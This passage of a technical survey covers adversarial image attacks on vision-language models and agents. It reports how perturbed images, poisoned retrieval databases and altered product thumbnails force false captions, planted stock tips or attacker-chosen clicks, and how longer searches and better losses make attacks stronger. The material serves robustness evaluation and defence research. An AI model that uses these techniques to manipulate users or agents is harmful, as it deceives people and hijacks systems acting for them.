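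### Making the output wrong

Schlarmann and Hein ran the untargeted attack on 1,000 samples from each of four datasets. They used CIDEr to score captions for COCO and Flickr30k images, and percentage accuracy to score answers to questions about OK-VQA and VizWiz images.

| Dataset | Budget | No context images | Four context images, attacker alters only the query | Four context images, attacker alters all five |
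|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | no attack | 84.01 | 94.56 | 94.56 |
| COCO | 1/255 | 9.59 | 11.30 | 11.09 |
| COCO | 4/255 | 1.69 | 2.14 | 1.87 |
| Flickr30k | no attack | 59.57 | 64.63 | 64.63 |
| Flickr30k | 1/255 | 7.45 | 8.51 | 7.45 |
| Flickr30k | 4/255 | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| OK-VQA | no attack | 34.72 | 32.92 | 32.92 |
| OK-VQA | 1/255 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| OK-VQA | 4/255 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
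| VizWiz | no attack | 17.94 | 23.61 | 23.61 |
| VizWiz | 1/255 | 3.05 | 4.68 | 2.74 |
| VizWiz | 4/255 | 2.06 | 2.58 | 2.09 |

In these experiments, control of the context images adds little, because changing the query image by 1/255 is enough to ruin the output. On COCO, the score falls from 94.56 to 11.30 when the attacker alters only the query image, and altering the four context images as well lowers it by another 0.21. The largest gap between altering only the query image and altering every image is on VizWiz at 1/255, where the two accuracies are 4.68% and 2.74%.

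Schlarmann and Hein conclude that context images help slightly with captions and almost not at all with questions. The benefit for captions mostly disappears relative to the clean scores, since the model also captions unaltered photographs better with four context images. At 1/255, it keeps 11% of its clean COCO score without context images and 12% with four clean ones.

In one row, OK-VQA at 4/255, altering all five images left slightly higher accuracy (1.22%) than altering only the query image (1.12%). This reflects an imperfect search, since an attacker who can alter all five images can also alter only the query image.

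The untargeted result holds for every attacker in the experiment, including the weakest, but the targeted result at 1/255 depends on which images the attacker can alter. Attacking only the query image failed to produce the password sentence for 46.8% of the photographs. That figure would greatly overestimate robustness in an application where the attacker can also alter the context images.

The exact numbers may not generalize. Schlarmann and Hein obtained them on one model, although they mention that an earlier version of OpenFlamingo with a different language model was similarly vulnerable. The two target sentences differ in both length and content, so the experiment cannot separate those effects. The numbers also depend on the step limit, since ten times as many steps raised targeted success at 1/255 in a zero-shot trial. With longer searches, the attacker who can alter only the query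 image might catch up, or both attackers might improve.

The two attacks also differ in two ways. An attacker who can alter all five images can influence the examples from which the model picks up its task, and has five times as many values to change. Attacking only the context images, or just one of them, would help to separate the two effects, but Schlarmann and Hein tested neither.

### When the attacker does not know the context

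A third party who plants a picture online usually cannot change the developer's context images and may not know what they are. Schlarmann and Hein's attacker had the exact examples and computed the perturbation with them in the prompt. That is realistic if the application's code is public, but otherwise the attacker has to guess what else will be in the prompt.

*An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) introduces CroPA, an attack on Flamingo-type models that aims to keep an altered image effective when the text prompt changes. In one experiment, the search for the altered image used no context images, but the test added two. The success rate fell, which the paper attributes to the difference between search and test conditions. CroPA still did better than the other attacks tested.

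Clean context images therefore lowered the success rate in this experiment but not in the one by Schlarmann and Hein. The attacks and targets differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. One simple explanation is that clean images may protect a model mainly when the attacker doesn't know what they are, so the protection would shrink once the attacker finds out.

Text given as context raises the same problem. Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, attacked only the vision encoders of three models, mostly at 8/255 or a much larger budget of 0.2. These attacks worked when a model received only the image. InstructBLIP's captions matched the right photograph's captions in 37.82% of cases before the attack and 1.9% after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

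On ScienceQA, a set of science questions that often come with explanatory text, the models lost only 8.10% of their accuracy, while the encoders lost 99.73% on the task used to compute the attack. Cui and colleagues suggest that the models lost so little because the text gave them another source of information and because many questions concerned something other than the content the attack targeted.

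Their attacker computed the perturbation without using the question or the language model, so the result shows that text helps against an attack that doesn't account for that text. An attacker with the full model and the exact question could optimize the perturbation directly to produce a wrong answer, as Schlarmann and Hein did on OK-VQA.

An attacker who does not know the context can also prepare for many possible ones. Schlarmann and Hein (2026) did this for chats in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*. In their scenario, a user finds an altered picture online, uploads it in the first message and then talks about other things while the picture stays in the model's context. When the user later asks which stock to buy, the model recommends GameStop. The attacker controls one image and none of the text, and cannot know how long the user will chat before asking.

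The perturbation has a budget of 8/255. The search for it rewards both a normal answer to the first message, so that the user suspects nothing, and the attacker's sentence in reply to the later question. During its 2,000 APGD steps, the search switches between conversations of different lengths, up to eight turns. The tests went up to 27 turns and included topics and wordings that the search had not used. In the tests, the model wrote fresh replies at every turn, so the conversation could drift away from the one the attacker had prepared for.

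An attack counted as successful only if the chosen message appeared at the right moment and not before. Schlarmann and Hein report that attacks could succeed after more than 25 unrelated turns on the open models Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5. Each test used only 20 pictures, so one picture changes the success rate by five percentage points. The results show that an attack can work despite unfamiliar text, but each conversation contained only one image, so they do not show whether it would also work with unfamiliar pictures.

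### Images that a system retrieves

Other applications collect their context automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a database for items related to the user's question and puts the best matches into the prompt. If the database draws on public websites, outsiders can add images to it, and the developer no longer decides which ones surround the query.

Here the user supplies a clean query image and the attacker supplies some of the context, which reverses the access in most of the experiments so far. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added five image-text pairs to a database of 481,782 pairs for each question they wanted to corrupt. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers, it gave the attacker's answer in up to 98% of cases. The attacker needed no access to the model and did not know what else was in the database.

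Five pairs are about 0.001% of that database, but this share is a poor measure of the attacker's influence on the answer, because the model receives only the few items that the search returns. If the search returns five items and the attacker's five rank highest, the attacker controls the entire retrieved context.

These attackers also write the text that accompanies their images. In Poisoned-MRAG, the text is designed to lead the model to the false answer, and the image and text together must resemble the user's query closely enough for the search to return them. One version of the attack keeps each image consistent with its text, so that the pair looks genuine, and uses gradients from the retrieval model to raise the pair's rank. It achieved 94% with the same answering model. Because these attacks rely heavily on false text, neither percentage measures the effect of altered pixels alone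 in a context image.

*Vis-Poison* (2026) considers an attacker who can publish one image per question but controls no text and has no access to the system's internals. The attacker edits a detail in a picture that is already relevant to the question. When a system captions the picture for its search index, the caption tends to describe the main scene and omit the detail. When a user later asks about that detail, the model processes the image and gives the attacker's answer.

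A perturbation budget does not fit this attack well. The edit changes a small region a lot, so it would exceed an L-infinity limit of 4/255 even though most of the picture stays the same. An attacker who publishes a new picture also only has to make it look plausible, not keep it close to an original, since the system and its users have nothing to compare it with.

Clean items in the retrieved context can still help. In *MM-PoisonRAG* (2025), attackers with access to the retrieval model scored 88.8% for getting their entry retrieved but only 56.8% for getting their answer from the model. The attack was weaker on the WebQA dataset when the attacker planted a single entry. The model there received two retrieved items, and *MM-PoisonRAG* explains that a genuine item next to the false one gave the model a chance to recover. A genuine document about the same subject can contradict a false one,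 whereas the clean context images in the OpenFlamingo experiment showed unrelated scenes and contained no information about the query image.

### One altered image among several

Some tasks have no separate query image. A user may ask a model to compare several photographs, all of which matter to the answer. Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, studied an attacker who can alter only some of these images and does not know how many others there will be, or in what order. Their example is someone who posts altered pictures on a web page that a model later reads along with other people's pictures.

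LAMP uses universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that the attacker can add to any picture. Ishmam and colleagues computed them on one open model, Mantis-CLIP, and tested them on that model and six others. They optimized the patterns to make the right answer less likely and to make the model give more attention to the altered images while it processes the clean ones. The added attention is meant to spread the damage to images that the attacker cannot touch. The optimization also includes a term meant to keep the attack working when the images appear in a different order.

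With two altered images and a budget of 12/255, the attack succeeded in 75.8% of cases on average over five benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier methods. Altering two images instead of one raised the success rate considerably at every budget tested, but altering more than two added little. The position of the altered images had a smaller effect. The attack worked best when it altered the first two images, slightly less well with the last two, and least well with the first and last.

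These results suggest that an attacker can do most of the possible damage without controlling every image, at least when the attacker will accept any wrong answer. However, Ishmam and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output is incorrect, so ordinary mistakes would inflate the success rates unless the study excluded questions that the model got wrong before the attack.

The attention term's contribution is also unclear. On one benchmark, the full attack succeeded in 73.4% of cases. The paper reports the success rate without the term as 70.3% in one place and 61.1% in another.

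### Web agents and the rest of the page

A web agent is a program that uses a model to operate websites for a user. It typically receives a screenshot of the whole page, and a seller on a shopping site may control one product picture in it. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) tested such an attacker on 200 tasks in simulated shopping, classifieds and forum sites. The attacker could alter a single picture by up to 16/256, almost the same as 16/255, and the picture took up less than 5% of the pixels in the agent's input. In each task, the attacker had a specific goal, such as making the agent add a certain product to the basket.

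The results depended heavily on how the agent read the picture. Some agents first run a captioning model on every picture and pass the captions to the main model along with the screenshot. Wu and colleagues gave their attacker the weights of such a captioner. The altered pictures made the captioner produce the attacker's text in 92% of captions. Agents that received these captions then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks when based on GPT-4o, and in 67% when based on the older GPT-4V.

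When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the attacker did not have its weights and computed the perturbation on several CLIP models instead. The success rate fell to 19%. It was 10% when there were no captions and GPT-4o saw the altered picture only as part of the screenshot.

A captioner explains much of this because it processes one image at a time. The attacker controls its whole visual input, even though that image is only a small part of the screenshot. The unaltered rest of the page can influence the agent only later, when the main model combines the caption with everything else. The share of pixels the attacker controls is therefore a poor estimate of the attacker's influence on such an agent.

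In a separate synthetic test, Wu and colleagues found that clean surroundings reduced the success of the CLIP-based attack, which is computed without the target model's weights. They varied the relative size of the altered picture and whether other text described the original picture. At the smallest relative size, 128/2048, the attack succeeded in 29% of cases without such text and 13% with it. At the largest, 256/512, it succeeded in 55% without the text and 38% with it.

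Wu and colleagues started every task on the page with the altered picture, so all these rates are for agents that have already reached it. They also chose tasks that a good agent could complete when nobody attacked it. Both choices make sense for measuring the effect of an attack, but the rates do not estimate how often such a picture would mislead an agent in everyday use.

A later experiment gave the attacker more knowledge and produced much higher success rates. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, also let the attacker alter only one picture on the page, such as a product thumbnail. But this attacker had the weights of the agent's main model and the code that turns its output into clicks. The attacker tried to make the agent click on the attacker's item instead of a competing one. At 16/255, the attack succeeded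 in 91.9% of cases on average, over four agent configurations and 2,250 tasks.

Han and colleagues also adapted the image attack of Wu and colleagues to the same tasks. It made the browser click on the attacker's item in only 8.9% to 15.6% of cases, depending on the agent. The newer attack succeeded far more often on the same tasks, which shows that the clean part of the page had not been protecting the agents very well. Testing with the older attack alone would have made them look fairly resistant to a single hostile image.

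Much of the difference comes from how the attacks handle a changing page. The agents in this study refer to each item by a label, such as a number, which can change when a website reorders its products. An attack that makes the model output "click on 3" fails if the attacker's product has become number 5. The older attack used a single screenshot, and across four groups of tasks and five models, its success rate never exceeded 5.5% once the attacker's picture had moved or the products around it had changed.

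Han and colleagues instead computed each perturbation over many rearranged pages, with different neighbours and positions, and matched the target to the correct label each time. They then measured how the clean pictures affected the attack in 420 shopping tasks, each with four items that suited the user's request. The attack succeeded in 97.4% of cases with one competing picture that the attacker had not prepared for, and in 91.4% with three. Changing the item's position had a larger effect, lowering the rate from 96.8% to 85.6%. When they varied both, the rate was 80.0% at the largest change of position.

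The length of the target text also affected the success rate, as it may have when OpenFlamingo had to produce two sentences. An agent's output usually contains an explanation, which the software discards, followed by the command it executes. When the attacker tried to force the whole output, an average of 88 tokens, the success rate was 70.4%. Targeting only the average of 9.5 tokens that determine the click raised it to 91.9% with the same pixel budget.

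The size of the altered picture also seems to matter. Attacks succeeded less often on home-service websites than on shopping sites. For one of the agents, the success rates were 69.0% to 80.1% on home-service websites and 90.0% to 98.2% on shopping sites. Han and colleagues point to the smaller thumbnails on the home-service pages, but also to requests that depend on written details such as a babysitter's experience.

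On the shopping tasks, the average success rate fell from 98.9% at a budget of 32/255 to 93.8% at 16/255 and 73.2% at 8/255. Even 8/255 is twice the larger budget in the OpenFlamingo experiment, and the success rate dropped steeply between 16/255 and 8/255, so it is risky to guess what a single altered product picture could achieve at 4/255 or 1/255.

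## Experiments that strengthen the attack within a fixed budget

A low success rate at a small budget may only mean that the search missed the harmful images. An experimenter can test for this by improving the search while keeping the budget, the model and the original images fixed. If the success rate rises, the earlier rate was at least partly due to a weak attack.

### The number of steps

Schlarmann and Hein tried this on 100 COCO photographs at 1/255, using OpenFlamingo without context images. They varied only the number of APGD steps.

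| Steps | CIDEr after the untargeted attack | Success rate of the targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

Extending the targeted attack at 1/255 from 500 to 5,000 steps made it succeed on at least 27 of the 44 photographs that had withstood the shorter attack. The success rate was still rising at 5,000 steps, so a longer search may have succeeded on some of the remaining 17. A test that stopped after 100 steps might have made the model look fairly robust to these attacks. Schlarmann and Hein's main experiments stopped at 500 steps, so their targeted success rates at 1/255 are probably well below what an attacker with more computing power could achieve.

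The untargeted attack needed far fewer steps than the targeted one. After ten steps, it had lowered the caption score to 38.57, from about 84 for clean photographs in the main experiment, while the targeted attack had not succeeded once. The targeted attack is harder because it has to make the model output every word of the target sentence in the right order.

The attacker needs the extra steps to work out which colour values should go up and which should go down. The steps aren't needed to move the values further, because APGD's first step in these experiments was as large as the budget, so a value could reach its limit immediately.

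Schlarmann and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B with its original CLIP encoder. They tried to make the model output each of six texts on 25 photographs. With 500 steps, all 150 attacks succeeded at 4/255 but only 59.3% did at 2/255, which alone would suggest that halving the budget protects the model in about four cases out of ten. With 10,000 steps, all 150 attacks succeeded at both budgets.

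The 500-step attack also made some texts look much harder to force than others. At 2/255, it produced an insult on all 25 photographs, the sentence about side effects after vaccination on 13, and a command to send an email on only 7. After 10,000 steps, the attack produced each text on all 25, so the differences at 500 steps reflected how many steps each text needed.

Schlarmann and Hein had made OpenFlamingo produce the same vaccination sentence for only 4% of photographs when they attacked it at 1/255 with 500 steps. The LLaVA result suggests that the step limit partly caused that low rate, but the size of its effect is unclear because the LLaVA experiment used a different model and twice the budget. Schlarmann and colleagues also hand-picked photographs of patients and syringes for this sentence, which may have made it easier to force.

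Published step counts still vary widely. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) uses 50 steps in all its experiments on four open models. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares models under a single 100-step APGD attack at 4/255 and 8/255, and adds a stronger combination of APGD attacks only at 8/255. Two papers can therefore report results at the same ε even though one attack ran for 50 steps and the other for 10,000.

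### Precision, restarts and the choice of captions

The number format also affects the search. Single precision stores about seven significant decimal digits and half precision about three. Half precision saves time and memory, but gradients too small for the format become zero, and the attack then leaves those colour values unchanged. If the software also stores the image in half precision, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, or an eighth of an 8-bit level, which is coarse for a search limited to one level in either direction.

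Schlarmann and colleagues found that single precision makes the attack stronger than half precision but takes more compute, so they combined the two. For each photograph, they ran 100 APGD steps in half precision against each of the five human captions in turn, dropping the photograph as soon as its caption score fell below 10. They then attacked the rest in single precision, starting from the perturbation that had lowered each photograph's score the most. On question-answering tasks, they also tried to force the answers "Maybe" and "Word".

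They compared this combined attack with the older method of Schlarmann and Hein, which runs one attack in single precision. They used 200 samples from COCO and 200 from VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The model was OpenFlamingo, with either the original CLIP encoder or one they had trained at 4/255 to resist attacks.

| Encoder and task | Budget | Older attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
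| Original, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 2/255 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| Original, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 4/255 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Hardened, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 2/255 | 67.9 | 30.4 |
| Hardened, COCO captions (CIDEr) | 4/255 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
| Original, VQAv2 (accuracy) | 2/255 | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| Original, VQAv2 (accuracy) | 4/255 | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| Hardened, VQAv2 (accuracy) | 2/255 | 38.0% | 26.3% |
| Hardened, VQAv2 (accuracy) | 4/255 | 29.8% | 21.4% |

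Both attacks ruined the captions with the original encoder, but the choice of attack mattered much more for the hardened encoder. At 2/255, the older attack left the hardened model with a score of 67.9, close to the 74.1 it achieved on clean photographs in a larger test. The combined attack reduced the score to 30.4, which shows that the older attack had exaggerated the hardened model's robustness.

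Relying on a single attack can also be misleading. At 4/255, the older attack left a higher caption score (55.6) than the combined attack did at 2/255 (30.4). The older attack therefore overestimated the worst-case score at 4/255 by at least 25 points.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of precision, because the combined attack also tried more captions and started its final search from a better point. The caption score compares the model's output with all five human captions, so if an attack makes only one of them unlikely, the model may still produce something close to another. More computing time doesn't explain the gain, since the combined attack took 40 minutes on average and the older one took 5 hours and 8 minutes. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses the same kind of staged attack at 2/255 and 4/255, also starting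 with 100 steps in half precision.

An attacker can also strengthen a search by restarting it from new random points in the ball, since one success is enough. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tested a defence with one to eight restarts of PGD. Robust accuracy fell from 85.2% to 54.9% on photographs of pets, and from 57.6% to 37.8% on pictures of textures. This defence also makes random choices whenever it processes an image, so repeated attempts may benefit from favourable random choices as well as better starting points.

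### Making the model see a different picture

Steps, precision and restarts affect how hard the attacker searches. The attacker also has to choose a loss, and a poor choice can waste most of the budget. Zhang and colleagues examined this with Qwen3-VL. Their attacker tries to make the model describe a target picture, say of a cat, by altering only a source picture, say of a dog.

Each position in the model's list of image vectors corresponds to a fixed region of the picture, and the TokRA method relies on this. It alters the source picture so that the vector at each position points in nearly the same direction as the target picture's vector there. Qwen3-VL feeds four such lists into its language model, one at the input and three at early layers, and TokRA aligns all four. The search takes 500 steps and uses no question or answer.

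For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran an output-based attack, which raises the probability that the model answers a question about the main object with the target's name. Schlarmann and Hein used a similar approach to force a model to output a specific sentence. The third method Zhang and colleagues tested was their targeted version of PA-Attack, which aligns vectors at a single earlier point in the encoder.

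The experiments used 469 pairs of COCO images at five budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The pairs covered 102 categories and ranged from closely related objects to very different ones. The model answered each question in a separate conversation. An attack counted as a full success only if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that the target was present, denied that the source object was present, and gave all its answers in proper language. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers.

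By this strict standard, TokRA almost never succeeded on images at 1/255. Its success rate was 8.7% at 2/255, 38.2% at 4/255, 64.4% at 8/255 and 72% at 16/255. The output-based attack stayed near 24% from 4/255 to 16/255, and PA-Attack did not succeed at any budget.

TokRA succeeded on most of the roughly three-quarters of images that withstood the output-based attack even at 16/255. The output-based attack's flat curve alone could have suggested that these images were safe. Zhang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the attack's loss, which rewards the target's name but does nothing to remove the source object, so the model can name the cat and still confirm that the image contains a dog.

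The output-based search's stopping rule probably contributed. The search stopped as soon as the target's name became the model's most likely answer, because longer searches made the model's language worse. Each step changed a colour value by at most half a level, so a search that stopped within eight steps changed no value by more than four levels and would have produced the same picture at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

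Changing which vectors TokRA aligns can also raise its success rate at 4/255 above 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the same 469 pairs, budget and number of steps. Aligning only the three lists for the language model's early layers succeeded in 50.1% of cases, about four times the 12.6% achieved by aligning only the list that enters at the model's input. Aligning the vectors just before the connecting module merged them succeeded in 47.1%.

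For Qwen3-VL at 4/255, these results support Zhang and colleagues' suspicion about weak attacks, and results for the older Qwen2.5-VL were similar. The low success rates on images at 1/255 and 2/255 may also reflect a weak attack, since another attack may do better. This is even clearer for LLaVA-1.5, because TokRA did not converge on it within 500 steps. Zhang and colleagues left that model out of their results rather than count it as robust.

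### The same attack on video

Zhang and colleagues also tested 128 pairs of five-second videos. TokRA met the strict standard on 35.9% of the pairs at 1/255 and on 63.3% at 2/255. The output-based attack reached 6.25% at 2/255, although its success rate on video kept rising with the budget.

The higher success rates on video do not establish that video is easier to attack than still images, because the images and videos came from different datasets with different content, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The questions also differed slightly, since the model had to name the main object in an image but could name an object or an activity in a video. The larger number of values an attacker can change in a video does not explain the gap by itself, because TokRA's success rate depended little on how many frames the model read.

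The output-based attack's success rate at 2/255 fell from 17.2% when the model was given 4 frames to 6.25% when it was given 20, mainly because the model more often confirmed the source object. The output-based attack altered all the frames together in at most 500 steps. TokRA altered the frames in pairs and ran 500 steps on each pair, so it also ran more steps per video.

Zhang and colleagues had the model's weights and altered exactly the frames that the model would read. A system that sampled the video at a different rate could pick unaltered frames. The researchers also did not test re-encoding, which most video websites apply to uploads, so the success rates do not predict what would happen to a video posted online.

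### How the success criterion moves the threshold

The strict standard counts an attack as a failure if the model reports both the source and the target. Counting every case in which the model confirms the target gives much higher success rates for the same altered images. The table shows TokRA's results under both standards.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL, strict standard | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, strict standard | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
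|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

One way to define the dangerous budget is as the one at which half the attacks succeed. For both models, that budget lies between 2/255 and 4/255 if confirming the target counts as success, and between 4/255 and 8/255 under the strict standard. On video at 1/255, the model confirmed the target in 70.3% of cases, about twice the strict success rate.

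The looser standard probably counts some successes that the attack did not cause. PA-Attack almost never made Qwen3-VL name the target in an image, yet the model confirmed the target in 8% to 12% of image cases at every budget and in 16.4% of video cases at 1/255. Some of these answers may be ordinary mistakes, and some source pictures may contain the target object. Subtracting about 8 points for such cases from TokRA's 35.0% at 2/255 would still leave the looser rate at about three times the strict one.

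Some of the attacks that fail the strict test could mislead a user badly. In one video at 1/255, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the model describe a film scene as someone peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but placed the action outdoors and kept the woman and the watermark from the original film. When asked for the main object, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither video. The attack failed the test because of that answer, although the detailed description was largely false.

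The criterion can also change which attack looks stronger. At 4/255, the output-based attack did better than TokRA when the model only had to name the main object, which was the task the attacker had optimised the image for. TokRA did better on every other question. PA-Attack had no strict success on images at 16/255, but it made the model deny the source object in 30.9% of them. It did so in 74.2% of videos at the same budget, which would be a strong result for an attacker who only wanted to hide an object.

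According to Zhang and colleagues, Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA output a chosen string in 94% of cases at 4/255, but could not make it assert a false fact consistently at that budget. A high success rate on an exact string therefore does not mean that the attacker has changed what the model reports about the picture in general. Exact-string tests can also understate an attack's success, because they count it as a failure when the model expresses the attacker's message in different words. *XSPA* (2026) makes a similar point about captions and open-ended answers, where exact matches and word overlap often miss changes in meaning.

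An AI judge can recognise such changes, but it also makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used a single judge for every answer and did not check its decisions against human ones, so an error in its judging could change all the strict rates. The yes-or-no questions leave less room for interpretation, so those results probably depend less on the judge.

### Changes inside the model that leave the answer alone

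Some attacks at 1/255 succeed by a measure unrelated to the model's answer. Ngnawé and colleagues studied massive activations, values inside a language model that become thousands of times larger than typical. In text, they normally appear at a fixed position near the start. In 10 of the 25 vision-language models tested, they could also appear in the vectors that represent parts of an image.

Ngnawé and colleagues used the models' weights to find the internal direction that triggers a massive activation. Their attack altered an image to push one of its vectors towards or away from that direction. They counted a value as a massive activation if it was at least 100 and also at least 1,000 times the median size in its layer. For each model, they tried to create a massive activation in 40 images that had none and to remove it from up to 40 images that had one.

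| Model | Created at 1/255 | Created at 2/255 | Removed at 1/255 | Removed at 2/255 | Yes-or-no answers unchanged at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 93% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 95% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 80% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
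| InternVL3.5-8B | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 53% | 58% | 100% | not tested | 100% |
| Pixtral-12B, 60 steps | not tested | not tested | 80% | 98% | 100% |

Pixtral had a massive activation on nearly every clean image, so the attack tried to remove it rather than create one. At 1/255, the attack failed on 20% of the 40 images with 60 steps but succeeded on all of them with 600 steps of the same size, so those 20% had looked resistant only because of the step limit. On Molmo2-8B, every 60-step attack at 2/255 failed, but attacks with 600 smaller steps succeeded on 35% of images.

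Ngnawé and colleagues evaluated the attacks on the Qwen and InternVL models using images saved as 8-bit files, so the successful attacks survived rounding. They evaluated the attacks on Pixtral and Molmo2 using unrounded values, so some of the successful ones might fail after the image is saved as an 8-bit file.

The larger budget sometimes gave a slightly lower success rate, as with Qwen3-VL-8B. For InternVL3.5-38B, Ngnawé and colleagues corrected for this by counting an image as broken at a given budget if an attack had succeeded at that budget or any smaller one. They explain that the search on this model often made no visible progress for a long time and then succeeded suddenly, so an attack could fail at a larger budget on an image that had been broken at a smaller one. Even with this correction, the success rate was only 85% at 64/255.

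The models' answers hardly changed. In one example at 1/255, the attack raised the largest value in InternVL3.5-14B from 204 to 19,628 times the median, and the model still answered "cheese". Across all attacks, including those on Molmo2 at larger budgets, 93% to 100% of yes-or-no answers stayed the same. Accuracy on open questions changed by at most 4.9 percentage points. Captions changed somewhat more for some models, and InternVL3.5-38B's CIDEr score fell from 84.1 to 73.9.

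This stability is weak evidence that answers are robust at 1/255, because the attack was not designed to change them. When Schlarmann and Hein aimed for wrong captions, they ruined OpenFlamingo's output with the same budget. Massive activations also seem to have little influence on most of these models' answers. When Ngnawé and colleagues suppressed these activations directly in eight of the models, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers on clean images stayed the same.

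At 1/255, the study's attack created a massive activation in Qwen3-VL-8B for 95% of the images tested, whereas TokRA almost never replaced the content of a still image at that budget on the same model. A 1/255 change is therefore large enough to disturb the model's internal calculations, but it is still unknown whether a better search could find one that replaces a still image's content.

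## Tests of defences at small and larger budgets

Most of the experiments so far attacked undefended models. To test a defence, researchers must also choose whether to use the budget its developers designed it for and whether the attacker knows how it works.

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) divides defences for models such as CLIP into training-time defences, test-time adaptation and training-free defences. Training-time defences typically use adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model further on attacked images. Developers can fine-tune CLIP's vision encoder alone and swap it into LLaVA or OpenFlamingo without retraining the rest of either model.

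### Two ways to fine-tune CLIP

CLIP has a vision encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which produce vectors in the same space. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a phrase t for each possible class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image vector. The score of class k is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

fₖ(x) = cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ)).

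TeCoA trains the vision encoder to give the right class on attacked images. If y is the right class out of K and z is the attacked image, the loss is

L_TeCoA = −log( exp(f_y(z)) / [exp(f₁(z)) + … + exp(f_K(z))] ).

For each training image, PGD searches the ball for the z that maximises this loss. The training step then adjusts the encoder to lower the loss on that z. PGD uses the encoder's current weights, so the attacks change as the encoder improves.

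Schlarmann and colleagues see two problems with this loss. The classes all come from one dataset, ImageNet, so the training can distort the vectors of pictures outside those classes. The cosine also depends only on a vector's direction, so the training could double an image vector's length without changing the loss. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the full vector, so their language models would then receive input unlike anything in their training.

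Their own method, FARE, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and compares the new encoder's vectors with the original ones:

L_FARE = the largest value of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖² over all z in the ball around x.

Suppose this loss is d² for some image. Every image in the ball, including the clean one, then has a new vector within distance d of the clean image's original vector. The new vector of any attacked version is therefore within 2d of the clean image's new vector. A small loss thus limits both the damage to clean images and the effect of an attack. But training only approximates the true maximum, using ten steps of PGD, so a low training loss does not certify that the encoder is robust.

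Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, which is about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP.

### Training at one budget and testing at another

Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with each method at 2/255 and 4/255. The number in each name is the training budget in 8-bit levels, so FARE-4 is FARE trained at 4/255. They put each encoder into OpenFlamingo and LLaVA-1.5-7B, without context images. They then attacked the complete model with full access to its weights, using their combination of half-precision and single-precision searches.

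The table averages CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and percentage accuracies on two question-answering datasets. The averages have no natural unit and are useful only for comparing encoders.

| Encoder | OpenFlamingo, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
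| FARE-2 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA-4 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE-4 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

In OpenFlamingo, the ranking of the encoders depends on the test budget. FARE-2 has a higher average score than TeCoA-2 at 2/255 (19.7 to 17.9) but a lower one at 4/255 (11.9 to 13.3). The same reversal appears in each of the four datasets, so it is not an artefact of averaging. In LLaVA, FARE-2 leads at both budgets, but its lead shrinks from 4.9 at 2/255 to 1.1 at 4/255.

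Training at a larger budget can also lower the score at a smaller one. In OpenFlamingo, FARE-4 scores higher than FARE-2 at 4/255 (14.3 against 11.9) but lower at 2/255 (18.4 against 19.7). This is consistent with the rule that robustness at 4/255 implies robustness at 2/255, because the rule applies to a single model, and FARE-2 and FARE-4 are different models. FARE-4 also starts from a lower clean score.

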